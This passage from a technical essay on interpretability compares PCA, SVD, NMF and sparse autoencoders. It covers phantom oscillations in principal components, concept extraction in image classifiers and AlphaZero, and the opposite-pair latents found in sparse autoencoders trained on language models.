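The simulations also show two less serious problems. The sign of each component is arbitrary, so the fourth map can show either a mound or a bowl, and in one run the fourth and fifth components swapped places. Novembre and Stephens reversed the shading of five of the published maps to make the similarities easier to see. Changes in sign or order are harmless if the reader knows about them, but they can make two runs look more different than they are.

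A significance test would not have ruled out the waves. In a simulated habitat along a line, 12 of at most 49 components were statistically significant, although uniform migration had produced them all. The same can happen in real data. Greenish warblers live in a ring around the Tibetan plateau. In genetic data from 105 birds, the first component followed their position along the ring, and the second followed their distance along it from its midpoint. The two components form a horseshoe when plotted against each other, and the second is largely a function of the first rather than a separate finding.

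These results show that the maps are weak evidence for the migrations, because uniform migration would produce similar maps. The migrations may still have happened.

In genetics, Engelhardt and Stephens (2010), in *Analysis of Population Structure*, describe PCA and admixture models as factorizations of the same matrix. Admixture models represent each person as a mixture of ancestral populations, with proportions that cannot be negative. Their own method, sparse factor analysis, allows either sign but favours zeros. It gave results similar to those of admixture models when people descended from a few clearly distinct populations, so sparsity could have much of the same effect as nonnegativity on such data.

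### Random walks and shifted signals

A high-dimensional random walk also produces waves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved what happens when every step is random and there are many more dimensions than steps. Independent steps are then almost orthogonal, and two positions resemble each other to the extent that they share earlier steps. If the walk has n steps, the position at step t along component k is proportional to:

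cos(πkt/n)

Component k accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second, and 91% for the first six combined. A few components can therefore explain most of the variance even if no low-dimensional process generated the data. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the predicted curves.

Researchers had been using PCA to plot the path of a network's weights during training. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared the theory with a linear model trained on small photographs and with ResNet-50, a large image classifier. In both cases, the distribution of variance resembled that of a random walk with drift. *The purposeful drunkard*, a forum post about such plots, recommends a "blanket suspicion of any pretty picture" from PCA when looking for consistent large-scale behaviour.

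Shifts in time create extra components in a different way. Suppose N neurons all carry the same bell-shaped signal z(t), with strengths aᵢ. If they respond at exactly the same time, one atom is enough. *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (2014) considers what happens if neuron i responds with a small shift τᵢ, as is likely when researchers record neurons in separate sessions and pool them. For small shifts, a Taylor expansion gives:

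aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t) + ½aᵢτᵢ²z″(t)

The data now contain the signal and its derivatives, each weighted differently across the neurons. The first derivative of a bell curve rises and then falls below zero, and the second has three lobes, so the extra components look like faster and faster oscillations. Kobak and colleagues found decision components in the monkey recordings that resembled each other's derivatives, and thought small timing differences were the likely cause.

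A sign constraint would change the shape of these components but wouldn't remove the extra ones. NMF atoms can't fall below zero, but NMF needs at least as many atoms as SVD to reconstruct the data exactly, so shifted copies of one nonnegative signal would still take several atoms. All these methods assume a fixed pattern, so they need extra components when the signal moves.

With larger shifts, the components hardly depend on the signal's shape. In a blog post, Konstantin (2012) drew 50 random numbers, repeated each five times to make a jagged signal, and created 1,000 copies shifted by random amounts. The components were sines and cosines. If the signal wraps around at the ends and every shift is equally likely, the covariance between two positions depends only on their distance around the circle. Any covariance matrix with this property has sines and cosines as components.

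But oscillations in principal components can also reflect real structure. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) studied a network trained to predict properties of atomic nuclei. The first two principal components of its vectors for the number of protons showed a periodic pattern and a split between even and odd numbers. Phantom oscillations typically have one frequency per component, with the lowest frequencies explaining the most variance. Alternation between even and odd is the fastest possible oscillation over whole numbers, so smoothness alone would not put it among the leading components. This makes an artifact less likely, but showing that the network uses the pattern would require an intervention.

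### Principal components of language models

Language models appear to represent very many features, most of them absent from any given piece of text. PCA orders its components by variance, and a feature that adds 10 units to the activations on one word in 1,000 contributes a variance of about 0.1, the same as one that adds 0.63 units on half of all words. Rare features therefore tend to end up in late components, mixed with many others. PCA also can't return more components than the layer has dimensions.

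In 2023, when SAEs for language models were new, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* compared them with PCA using OpenAI's automatic interpretation protocol. GPT-4 read five text fragments on which a feature was highly active and wrote an explanation, such as "the dollar sign symbol". GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the feature's activation on each word of ten other fragments, five with high activations and five chosen at random. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

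The team's early tests used Pythia-70M, a very small language model. In an MLP with 2,048 neurons, about the first 30 principal components tended to be highly interpretable, but the later ones were not noticeably more interpretable than single neurons. SAE latents scored higher than both. The comparison favored PCA, because the team scored its leading components but took SAE latents in no particular order.

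The SAE may also have had an advantage over the principal components because it applied a threshold and they did not. Its encoder's bias was almost always negative, so the ReLU set weak activations to zero as well as negative ones. To see whether this explained the scores, the team added a threshold to random directions, which did not noticeably improve their overall score. They also removed the bias from the SAE latents, which still beat neurons and random directions. So the SAE had found better directions, and its higher score did not come only from cutting off weak and negative values. On random fragments, however, explanations of the latents became almost useless without the bias. The team did not report a test of principal components with a threshold.

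In the residual stream, the SAE latents had no advantage over individual coordinates when the team scored highly active and random fragments together, but they beat all the baselines when the team scored the two groups separately. The combined score was a problem because some coordinates stayed high throughout a fragment, for example in text full of numbers. An explanation could raise the combined score by distinguishing such fragments from random ones, without predicting anything about individual words.

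This kind of test, like the coherence measures for topics, covers only one end of a signed direction, because GPT-4 was given only the fragments with the highest values. One could split each component into two nonnegative ones, for its positive and negative parts, and explain them separately. This would describe both ends, but the directions would stay the same, so a component that mixed several features would still mix them.

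The published paper also tested faithfulness, using pairs of sentences that lead the model to predict different names. The team replaced features of the model's activations on one sentence with those from the other, and counted how many replacements it took to bring the model's output close to the desired one. SAE latents required fewer replacements than either principal components or the latents of an autoencoder trained without a sparsity penalty. Both autoencoders had nonnegative codes, so the sign constraint can't explain the difference between them, which suggests that sparsity does.

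All of these models were small by later standards. The leading components may still be useful, since some SAE latents lie along them and researchers have found interpretable principal components in image classifiers.

### Singular vectors of the weights

SVD can also be applied to a network's weights, without recording any activations. For a weight matrix W and an input vector x:

Wx = Σ σᵢuᵢ(vᵢ·x)

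Each term projects the input onto the direction vᵢ, scales the result by the singular value σᵢ, and outputs it along uᵢ. The atoms here describe what the matrix can do rather than what the data contain. They do not depend on how often an input occurs, so smoothness or shifts in a dataset do not directly affect the calculation.

Beren Millidge and Sid Black (2022), in *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices are Highly Interpretable*, applied SVD to the weight matrices of MLPs and attention heads in GPT models. They compared the singular vectors with the model's word embeddings and listed the closest words. Many lists had a clear common theme. Deleting a singular vector from the weights changed the model's predictions more for words related to its theme than for other words.

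So orthogonal atoms with free signs can be readable, even without a sparsity constraint. The deletions are better evidence of this than the lists. Related words have similar vectors in a language model, so even an arbitrary direction may rank some of them together. The lists also leave out the words at the opposite end of uᵢ, which the term promotes when vᵢ·x is negative.

Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick (2024) tested the functional role of such directions more directly in *Talking Heads*. They used SVD on the weights of attention heads to predict which heads communicate across layers, including connections that earlier researchers had found by running the model. They then used the mechanism to edit the model's activations and weights, which often raised its accuracy at recalling an item from a list by more than 20%. A few singular vectors were enough to describe these connections,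 which suits SVD because a low-rank approximation can capture a connection that uses only a few dimensions. But SVD chooses orthogonal axes within those dimensions, so if two features share a connection along overlapping directions, it will mix them, just as PCA mixes overlapping causes in activations.

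## Image classifiers and AlphaZero

Plain NMF suits convolutional networks, though not most language models. Convolutional networks apply the same small detectors at every position in an image and usually pass each layer's output through a ReLU, which makes it nonnegative. Researchers can therefore run NMF, PCA and clustering on the same layer and compare the results.

### From activations to heat maps

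For one image, a convolutional layer outputs a block of numbers with height h, width w and c channels. Each channel is one detector, and its h × w values measure how strongly it responded at each position. A deep layer might have 14 by 14 positions and 512 channels, so 512 numbers describe each patch of the image.

To apply NMF, researchers flatten each image's block into a matrix with one column per position, then place the matrices of all n images side by side. The combined matrix X has c rows and n·h·w columns, and NMF approximates it as DC. With ten blocks of the size above, X has 512 rows and 1,960 columns.

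Each atom in D is a direction in the space of channels, a set of detectors that tend to be active together. The matching row of C has one number for every position in every image. Splitting this row into n grids of size h by w gives one heat map per image, which shows where the atom is present. The grids are much coarser than the photographs, so the heat maps look blurred when enlarged. For a new image, one can keep D fixed and solve only for the codes.

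Unlike the atoms of the face photographs, these atoms are not tied to fixed pixels. All positions share the same channels, so an atom for legs can be active wherever a leg appears. The factorization also ignores how the positions are arranged, since shuffling the columns of X would give the same atoms. If a heat map forms a compact patch on an elephant's head, that shape comes from the activations and not from NMF. (Neighbouring positions respond to overlapping parts of the image, which by itself makes heat maps fairly smooth.)

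### Neuron groups and object parts

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah et al., 2018) applied this procedure to the image classifier GoogLeNet. A layer can have tens of thousands of neurons, counting each channel at each position separately. The article replaced them with a few "neuron groups", computed separately for each image because the groups from one image do not suit another. Olah and colleagues wrote that NMF represents the activations less efficiently than a factorization without the constraint. They added that, in their experience, its groups seem "more independent and semantically meaningful", but they reported no test of this.

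Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, factorized many images together, so that one atom could mark matching regions in all of them. They mostly used VGG-19, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. On pictures of a gymnast, one atom covered most of her body. Using two atoms separated her midsection from her limbs, using three separated her arms from her legs, and a fourth picked out the beam. The method also found parts of the pyramids and the Taj Mahal, neither of which is an ImageNet category.

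To measure this, Collins and colleagues turned the heat maps into outlines and compared them with outlines drawn by hand. The score is the area where the two overlap, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. With one atom, the outline should match the main object:

| Image set | Best earlier method | One atom | One atom, refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephants | 75% | 65% | 76% |
| Taj Mahal | 91% | 41% | 51% |
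| Pyramids | 57% | 57% | 70% |
| Gymnast | 94% | 43% | 52% |
| Statue of Liberty | 94% | 49% | 62% |

The refinement is a separate step that sharpens the heat maps. Collins and colleagues call these results comparable with earlier methods, which is fair for the elephants and pyramids but not for the other three sets. The method did better on the larger PASCAL VOC 2007 collection, where the task was to draw a box around the object shared by a set of images. It succeeded on 42.9% of images, or 43.5% with refinement, compared with 42.0% for the best earlier method.

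However, none of these numbers is evidence for nonnegativity. A nonnegative matrix always has a best single-atom approximation with no negative entries, so NMF and SVD give the same answer when k is one, and the sign constraint only matters with two or more atoms. Collins and colleagues argue that cancellation makes PCA's factors hard to interpret, but their experiments do not include PCA.

With several atoms, the scores for parts varied widely. Four atoms on the elephants gave 58% for torso, back and head together, 36% for the head, 20% for the torso and 16% for the legs. On photographs of cows, three atoms scored 41% for heads, 59% for necks and torsos, and 22% for legs, compared with 42%, 61% and 31% for a method trained on labelled parts. The gap was larger for horses, with 29% for heads against 47%. To label the atoms, Collins and colleagues only had to look at the heat maps of five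 images out of about 140.

The best number of atoms was usually between three and five, but this partly reflects how finely the human labels divide an object. With three atoms on motorbikes, two matched the label "wheel" and looked like duplicates, but in the heat maps one covered the tops of the wheels and the other the bottoms, parts that the labels do not separate. With four atoms, one marked riders, who appear in 60% of the photographs. Scores were also distinctly lower for ResNet-101 than for the VGG models.

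### Matching concepts to pictures

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, did compare NMF with PCA, and also with k-means clustering. They factorized the last convolutional layer, which in many networks feeds into only two more steps: an average over positions and a linear classifier. If w is the classifier's weight vector for one class and b its bias, the score for that class is:

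score = Σₐ (w·dₐ) c̄ₐ + w·r̄ + b

Here dₐ is an atom, c̄ₐ is its average code over the image, and r̄ is the average of what the factorization did not reconstruct. Each atom has a fixed weight, w·dₐ, and contributes that weight times its average code, so the decomposition shows exactly how much each concept added to a prediction and how much the explanation leaves out.

Zhang and colleagues tested faithfulness by replacing the activations with reconstructions and checking whether the network made the same predictions. They fitted separate dictionaries for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and for 200 bird species, with 5 to 50 atoms each. PCA reproduced the predictions best. NMF came close but fell further behind as the number of atoms grew, and k-means did worst. PCA can use negative numbers and stores the mean separately, which gives it an extra pattern. Its reconstructions can contain negative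 activations that a ReLU would never output, but these do little harm here because the rest of the network is linear.

The interpretability test had 157 participants, recruited online and each assigned to one method and one network. Each question showed an image with one concept highlighted, along with five candidate concepts represented by example pictures. Participants chose the candidate that matched the highlighted region, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

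| Network and images | NMF | K-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74% | 66% | 38% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 63% | 45% | 40% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81% | 79% | 57% |

NMF was significantly better than PCA in all three cases, but significantly better than k-means only with Inception-V3. Most other measures, including satisfaction with the explanations, showed no significant difference. In the first row, participants who saw PCA concepts were right only half as often as those who saw NMF concepts, but both groups were equally confident, at 78%. People's impressions of an explanation can therefore be a poor guide to whether they understand it.

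NMF's advantage over PCA is large, between 23 and 37 points, but as with the faces, it does not measure the effect of signs alone. K-means, which satisfies the same sign constraints as NMF here, beat PCA by 29 points in one case and by only 5 in another. The test is also one-sided, like word intrusion, because both the highlighted regions and the examples came from high values.

### CRAFT

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) also used NMF, but on random crops of each image. They averaged each crop's activations over all positions, so each column of X describes a whole crop. They preferred this to the method of Zhang and colleagues, which they said treats grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts. But that method flattens the activations, which discards position, so this should happen only if the network's channels respond differently to grass in the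 two places.

Averaging can also merge parts that occur together. Suppose a head gives the activations (4,0) at one position and a torso gives (0,2) at another. Flattening keeps these as two columns, and NMF can use them as two atoms. Averaging over the two positions gives (2,1). If every crop contains a head and a torso in these proportions, NMF cannot separate them from the averaged data. Random crops help if some contain only the head or only the torso.

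A second kind of merging happens inside the network. To give all pictures of a class the same label, a classifier must bring their activations closer together, so several concepts may have blended into one by the last layers. CRAFT therefore lets the user split an unclear concept. It selects the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and runs NMF again on their activations in an earlier layer.

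To test this, Fel and colleagues showed people five crops and asked them to pick the one that came from a different concept. Among 36 machine-learning experts, 70% of answers were correct for the original concepts and 75% for the smaller ones. Among 37 other participants, the figures were 61% and 67%. Only the increase among the non-experts was statistically significant. When asked whether the original or the smaller concept fitted a crop better, about three quarters of participants chose the smaller one.

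A concept that people recognize may still be irrelevant to the network's decision. CRAFT measures relevance by intervention. It multiplies each code by a random number Mᵢ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and runs the rest of the network to get an output Y. The importance of atom i is its total Sobol index:

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all M except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the variance in Y from changing Mᵢ while the other multipliers are fixed, averaged over the values of those multipliers. If Y were 3M₁ + M₂, the first atom would have an importance of 0.9 and the second 0.1. Removing concepts in order of importance changed the network's output faster than removing them in a gradient-based order. The same was true with PCA and ICA, so this measure of importance doesn't depend on nonnegative codes.

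The main human study used an existing benchmark, in which participants look at a classifier's decisions with or without explanations and then predict its decisions on new images. The score is the accuracy of participants who saw explanations divided by the accuracy of those who saw none. The methods compared included standard heat maps, which show only where the important pixels are, and ACE, which clusters segments of images.

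| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best heat-map method | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and their locations | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

On huskies and wolves, participants with the full CRAFT explanations predicted 94% of the classifier's decisions correctly on average, compared with 62% for participants without explanations. On leaves, participants with CRAFT did only slightly better than those with heat maps, and on foxes they did worse than those with no explanation. The study supports concept explanations for some tasks, but it can't show what the sign constraint contributed, because it had no PCA condition and ACE differs from CRAFT in how it divides images as well as in how it factorizes them.

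### Where PCA does better

A later comparison measured several properties of the factorizations themselves. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, applied PCA, k-means and NMF to the second-to-last layer of three image classifiers, using ten ImageNet classes. Each cell gives the results for EfficientNetV2, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, in that order:

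| Measure | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.60 / 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.66 / 0.84 | 0.63 / 0.57 / 0.75 |
| Share of codes that are zero | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.68 / 0.44 / 0.64 |
| Instability | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.43 | 0.07 / 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.14 / 0.16 |
| Distance between distributions | 0.47 / 0.17 / 0.24 | 0.46 / 0.21 / 0.33 | 0.38 / 0.21 / 0.24 |
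| Out-of-distribution score | 2.44 / 0.36 / 0.16 | 1.76 / 0.29 / 0.15 | 1.98 / 0.29 / 0.15 |

Lower is better in every row except the second. Instability measures how much the atoms change when the method runs on different subsets of the images. The distance between distributions measures how much the reconstructions as a whole differ from the original activations. The out-of-distribution score measures how far each reconstruction lies from the nearest real activations.

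PCA necessarily had the lowest reconstruction error on all three networks. It also matched the distribution best on ResNet50 and tied with NMF on MobileNetV2. K-means was the sparsest and most stable. NMF was the sole best method only once, in matching the distribution on EfficientNetV2, but it was never the sole worst. Its reconstruction error was just 0.02 to 0.03 above PCA's. These results support Fel and colleagues' recommendation of NMF as a compromise.

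Comparing NMF with PCA never isolates the sign constraint, because NMF also produces many zeros. As the second row shows, about half or more of its codes were zero even though it had no sparsity penalty. A reader who finds NMF atoms clearer may be responding to these zeros, to the lack of subtraction, or to both. The study did not measure readability directly, relying instead on example pictures and earlier human studies.

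PCA's instability may be partly an effect of how it was measured. Fel and colleagues matched the atoms from different runs in the best possible order and computed the cosine of the angle between each matched pair. They describe allowing for changes in order but not in sign, so a component that came back with its arbitrary sign flipped would count as completely different. The cosine also favours NMF and k-means, because it can't be negative for two nonnegative atoms, even unrelated ones.

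PCA and NMF also handle patterns shared by a whole class differently. If every picture of a dog contains a head that activates the layer equally strongly, the head adds no variance, and PCA may leave it out of its components. NMF has to reconstruct the head in every picture, but it can spread the head over several atoms, as it did with the torso of the stick figures. Factorizing one class at a time makes both problems more likely, because pictures of the same class have more in common.

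### Chess positions

People choose an image classifier's categories, so it is perhaps unsurprising that its activations contain human concepts. But AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used NMF to look for concepts without specifying them in advance.

AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks, and each outputs 256 channels for each of the board's 64 squares. A block adds its result to its input, as in a transformer's residual stream, but then applies a ReLU, so the activations stay nonnegative. McGrath and colleagues flattened the activations for 10,000 chess positions into a matrix of 256 rows and 640,000 columns per block. They used 36 atoms for each block, 720 in total, and drew each atom's codes on the board.

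Several atoms matched ideas from chess:

- In the first block, one atom marked squares that the player could reach by moving diagonally, but only up to three squares away and towards the upper right. Later blocks extended the range. Each convolution passes information only between neighbouring squares, so the network needs several blocks to follow a bishop across the board.
- Other atoms did the same for the opponent's diagonal moves.
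- In the third block, an atom counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, which would help in calculating exchanges.
- Another atom appeared to mark good moves for the player, such as capturing an undefended queen.

Most atoms in the later blocks remained unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the number of atoms may have been wrong, that the atoms may represent something too complex to understand without first understanding the earlier blocks, or that the activations at a square may no longer describe that square. The architecture encourages activations to stay aligned with the board but does not force them to.

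Human concepts can still be present in the later blocks, despite the unexplained atoms. In the same study, linear probes, simple models trained to predict a chosen concept from the activations, could recover many of these concepts. Probes for threats and captures often became more accurate in deeper blocks. Some of the concepts were differences between the two players, such as who has more pieces. A probe can compute such a difference by subtracting one channel from another, but NMF would have to represent each side separately or add a constant. McGrath and colleagues did not try a signed factorization, so it is unknown whether this limitation made the later atoms harder to interpret.

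Even the explained atoms have not passed a strict test. Their interpretations held for most of a random sample of positions, but McGrath and colleagues say an interpretation needs quantitative checks, ideally by changing the input, before it can count as definitive. Some individual neurons could be interpreted without any factorization. For example, a few in the first block responded to a bishop or queen that could move diagonally from a particular square.

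### Vision models with signed activations

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that NMF would work with any activation function that has nonnegative outputs, not just ReLU. But many newer vision models have activations of both signs. Fel, Lubana and colleagues studied several of them in *Archetypal SAE* (2025), including DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without labels. They replaced NMF with semi-NMF and with convex NMF, in which every atom is a weighted average of data points.

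They compared these methods with three ordinary kinds of SAE. One penalizes the sum of the codes, TopK keeps only a fixed number of the largest codes, and JumpReLU sets codes below a threshold to zero. They also introduced an SAE whose atoms must stay close to the data. For this they summarized the activations with 32,000 cluster centres, the columns of a matrix P, and built the dictionary as:

D = PW + Λ

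The entries of W are nonnegative and each of its columns sums to one, so the columns of PW are weighted averages of the centres. The relaxed archetypal SAE adds a matrix Λ that allows small deviations from these averages, and the strict version omits it. The nonnegativity constraint applies to the weights that combine the centres into atoms, not to the entries of the atoms. Unlike a constraint on entries, it doesn't depend on the choice of axes, because rotating the data rotates the averages in the same way.

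The table shows results for DINOv2, with 2,000 atoms and about 90% of the codes at zero. Stability is the average cosine between matched atoms from runs with different random seeds, so 1 means the runs agree completely.

| Method | Variance explained | Stability | Distance of atoms from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with penalty | 84% | 0.710 | 0.451 |
| TopK SAE | 90% | 0.542 | 0.551 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 90% | 0.539 | 0.551 |
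| Semi-NMF | 67% | 0.925 | 0.430 |
| Convex NMF | 55% | 0.933 | 0.087 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89% | 0.927 | 0.060 |

Semi-NMF and the three ordinary SAEs have the same sign constraints, the same number of atoms and similar sparsity, but they differ greatly in fit and stability. Any solution an SAE finds also satisfies the constraints of semi-NMF, so the best semi-NMF solution with equally sparse codes must fit at least as well. The 67% therefore comes from how semi-NMF was optimized, not from a limit of the method.

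Fel and colleagues suggest that ordinary SAEs are unstable because of the dictionary's gradient, which is proportional to DCCᵀ − XCᵀ. The XCᵀ term pulls atoms towards the data, but the DCCᵀ term depends on the current dictionary and so, indirectly, on its random starting point. This can't be the whole explanation, because semi-NMF minimizes the same squared error and its gradient has the same two terms, yet it was stable.

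High stability could also mean that the atoms are less distinct. In the semi-NMF dictionary, a single direction accounts for 19% of the atoms' total squared length, compared with 0.7% for TopK. Atoms that share a direction are easier to match between runs. The figure for the relaxed archetypal SAE is 17%, so some of its stability may have the same cause. Unlike semi-NMF, it explains almost as much variance as the best SAEs.

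In a further test, the researchers made collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and passed them through four vision models. They gave each method as many atoms as there were objects. For each object, they then looked for the one atom whose code, when above some threshold, best predicted that the object was present. The ranges cover the four models:

| Method | Signs of the codes | Accuracy |
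|---|---|---|
| PCA | either | 80–83% |
| ICA | either | 81–84% |
| Semi-NMF | nonnegative | 83–84% |
| Convex NMF | nonnegative | 76% |
| Ordinary SAEs | nonnegative | 80–83% |
| Archetypal SAEs | nonnegative | 94–96% |

Scores around 80% are less impressive than they look, because always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time with 20 equally common objects, though only 56% of the time with nine. Semi-NMF beat PCA by 0.4 to 3.5 points, but the test favours nonnegative codes because it gives no credit for signalling an object with a low value. On ResNet50, ICA did slightly better than semi-NMF. Convex NMF and the strict archetypal SAE both use nonnegative codes and build atoms by averaging data, but their scores differ by almost 20 points. The encoder and the training mattered much more than the signs of the codes.

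The archetypal dictionaries also matched the directions that the classifiers use more closely. For each class, Fel and colleagues found the atom most similar to that class's weight vector in the classifier's last layer. On ResNet50 with about 32,000 atoms, the average similarity was 0.62 for the best archetypal version and 0.31 for TopK. The results also depended on the amount of relaxation. On ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, the loosest version scored lower than TopK when both had 512 atoms, but much higher when both had 32,000.

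Atoms with entries of both signs can cancel even when the codes are nonnegative. Two atoms that are active together can point in partly opposite directions, so each removes some of what the other adds. Fel and colleagues measured this "negative interference" on DINOv2 and found values of 136 for TopK and 243 for JumpReLU, but 0.005 for semi-NMF and 0.012 for the relaxed archetypal SAE. The measure grows with the size of the codes, so differences in scale may explain part of the gap. Still, methods with the same sign constraints can differ greatly in how much their atoms cancel.

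## Opposite pairs in the retina and in sparse autoencoders

A single nonnegative unit is poorly suited to representing a quantity that varies above and below a middle value, so a nonnegative code can use two units, one for values above the middle and one for values below it. In the retina, ON cells fire more when light gets brighter, and OFF cells fire more when it gets darker. SAEs trained on language models contain similar pairs of latents, whose atoms point in nearly opposite directions. These antipodal pairs are the clearest artifact of nonnegative codes, although the network may really use the quantity that a pair represents.

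### When one channel is enough

Splitting a variable can save energy because neither an ON nor an OFF neuron needs a baseline, as in the earlier example with four neurons. But the brain does not split every variable, and Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin conjectured in 2015 that sparse variables need only one channel. Dorrell and colleagues confirmed this mathematically in *Convex Efficient Coding*, which also contains the identifiability theorem for a form of semi-NMF.

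Their model is a population of neurons with nonnegative firing rates z(I). A linear readout with weights w, plus a constant, must recover the variable I exactly. The rates can be any nonnegative function of I, and the best population minimizes:

⟨‖z(I)‖²⟩ + λ‖w‖²

The optimal population has at most two kinds of neuron. One kind fires in proportion to I − b when I is above some dividing value b, and the other fires in proportion to b − I when I is below b. Each kind is silent otherwise.

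A channel that carries a signal s with gain α incurs a penalty of α²⟨s²⟩ for its firing and λ/α² for its readout weight of 1/α. At the best gain, these sum to 2√(λ⟨s²⟩), which is proportional to the root mean square of the signal. For a variable I spread evenly between −1 and 1, a single channel has to carry I + 1, whose root mean square is 1.15. Two channels that divide the range at zero have root mean squares of 0.41 each, or 0.82 together, so splitting the signal gives a lower total penalty.

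Now suppose that the lowest value of I is zero, and compare a single ON channel with a code that moves the dividing value slightly above zero, to b. The new OFF channel fires only when I = 0, which costs b√Prob(I=0). The ON channel fires a little less, which saves b⟨I⟩/√⟨I²⟩. A single channel is therefore best if:

Prob(I = 0) > ⟨I⟩² / ⟨I²⟩

Checking a small shift is enough because this problem is also convex in the dot products between responses. For example, if I is zero with probability q and otherwise spread evenly between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is 0.75(1 − q), and one channel is enough once q exceeds 3/7 (about 43%).

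In simulations, the range covered by the OFF neurons shrank as zeros became more common, and these neurons disappeared at the predicted threshold. Dorrell and colleagues use this result to explain why dense retinal codes have ON and OFF channels while sparse codes in the cortex do not. They did not test the threshold on recorded neurons.

### Dense latents in Gemma 2

SAE latents are supposed to be active rarely, but some are active on 10% to 50% of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. These dense latents are hard to interpret from the text that activates them, and some researchers have added penalties to SAE training to eliminate them. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) investigated whether dense latents are by-products of training. They mainly studied Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, using published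 JumpReLU SAEs with about 16,000 latents per layer.

Many of the dense latents turned out to have an opposite partner. To measure this, Sun and colleagues gave each latent i an antipodality score:

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) · cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

Here eᵢ is the latent's row of encoder weights and dᵢ is its atom. If both cosines are −0.95, their product is 0.90. Two nearly identical latents would also score highly, but Sun and colleagues checked that scores close to 1 came only from opposite pairs. Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The same relationship between density and antipodality appeared in TopK SAEs and in GPT-2, an older language model. According to the workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, the two members of a pair are never active on the same token.

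Sun and colleagues then tested whether SAE training produces dense latents regardless of the data. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25, found the subspace spanned by its dense latents, and removed that subspace from the activations. A new SAE trained on the remaining activations learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. Both results held for SAEs with 16,384 and with 32,768 latents.

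This ties the dense latents to particular directions in the model's activations. But it does not explain why so many of these directions have two latents, because every SAE in the test had nonnegative codes. The June 2025 version of the paper contains no experiment with signed codes. However, *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) credits Sun and colleagues with finding that the pairs disappear with AbsoluteTopK, an activation function that keeps the codes with the largest absolute values and lets them be negative. This is consistent with *AbsTopK*, which proposes an SAE of this kind and argues that nonnegativity splits one axis of meaning into separate features.

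### Splitting at the median

Dorrell worked out when a pair is optimal for a dictionary with nonnegative codes, atoms of length one and a penalty on the sum of the codes. The reconstruction also includes a constant b, the decoder's bias. If the data consist of a single variable x and the penalty is small, the reconstruction is almost exact:

x = b + z₊ − z₋

One latent represents how far x is above b, and the other how far below. The average penalty is then proportional to the average distance between x and b, which is smallest when b is the median of x. With only one latent, b has to be at one end of x's range, because the latent can move the reconstruction in only one direction.

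The table compares the two options for four variables, leaving out the constant factor in the penalty:

| Variable | Cost with one latent | Cost with two |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly between −1 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 for 30% of inputs, otherwise spread evenly between 0 and 1 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 0 for 70% of inputs, otherwise 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0 for 30% of inputs, otherwise 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The threshold follows from moving b slightly above the minimum. Inputs at the minimum now need the second latent, while the others need a little less of the first. This lowers the total only if fewer than half of the inputs are at the minimum. Dorrell therefore concludes that a variable needs one latent if it is active less than half the time and a pair if it is active more often. The variable in the last row of the table is an exception. It is active on 70% of inputs, but a dictionary can set b to 1 and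 use a single latent for its absence. More generally, one latent is enough if at least half of the inputs share either the lowest or the highest value.

This threshold differs from the retina model's because the penalty adds up the codes instead of their squares. For a variable that is either zero or spread evenly between 0 and 1, one unit is enough once 50% of its values are zero, compared with 43% in the retina model.

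A third latent never helps, even when the variable has a distant cluster of high values that the latent could represent. In one dimension, its atom would have to point the same way as an existing one, and moving activity between the two latents that share a direction would change neither the reconstruction nor the penalty. When Dorrell optimized ten units to represent one variable, eight stayed inactive.

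With b at the median, each member of a pair is active on at most half of the inputs, which is consistent with the range of 10% to 50% for dense latents. But this explanation does not directly apply to the TopK SAEs in which Sun and colleagues also found pairs, because TopK SAEs limit the number of active latents instead of penalizing the sum of their activations. For a variable spread evenly over its range, a single latent and a pair both require about one active latent per input. A pair uses fewer active latents only if many inputs are close enough to the middle for both latents to stay off.

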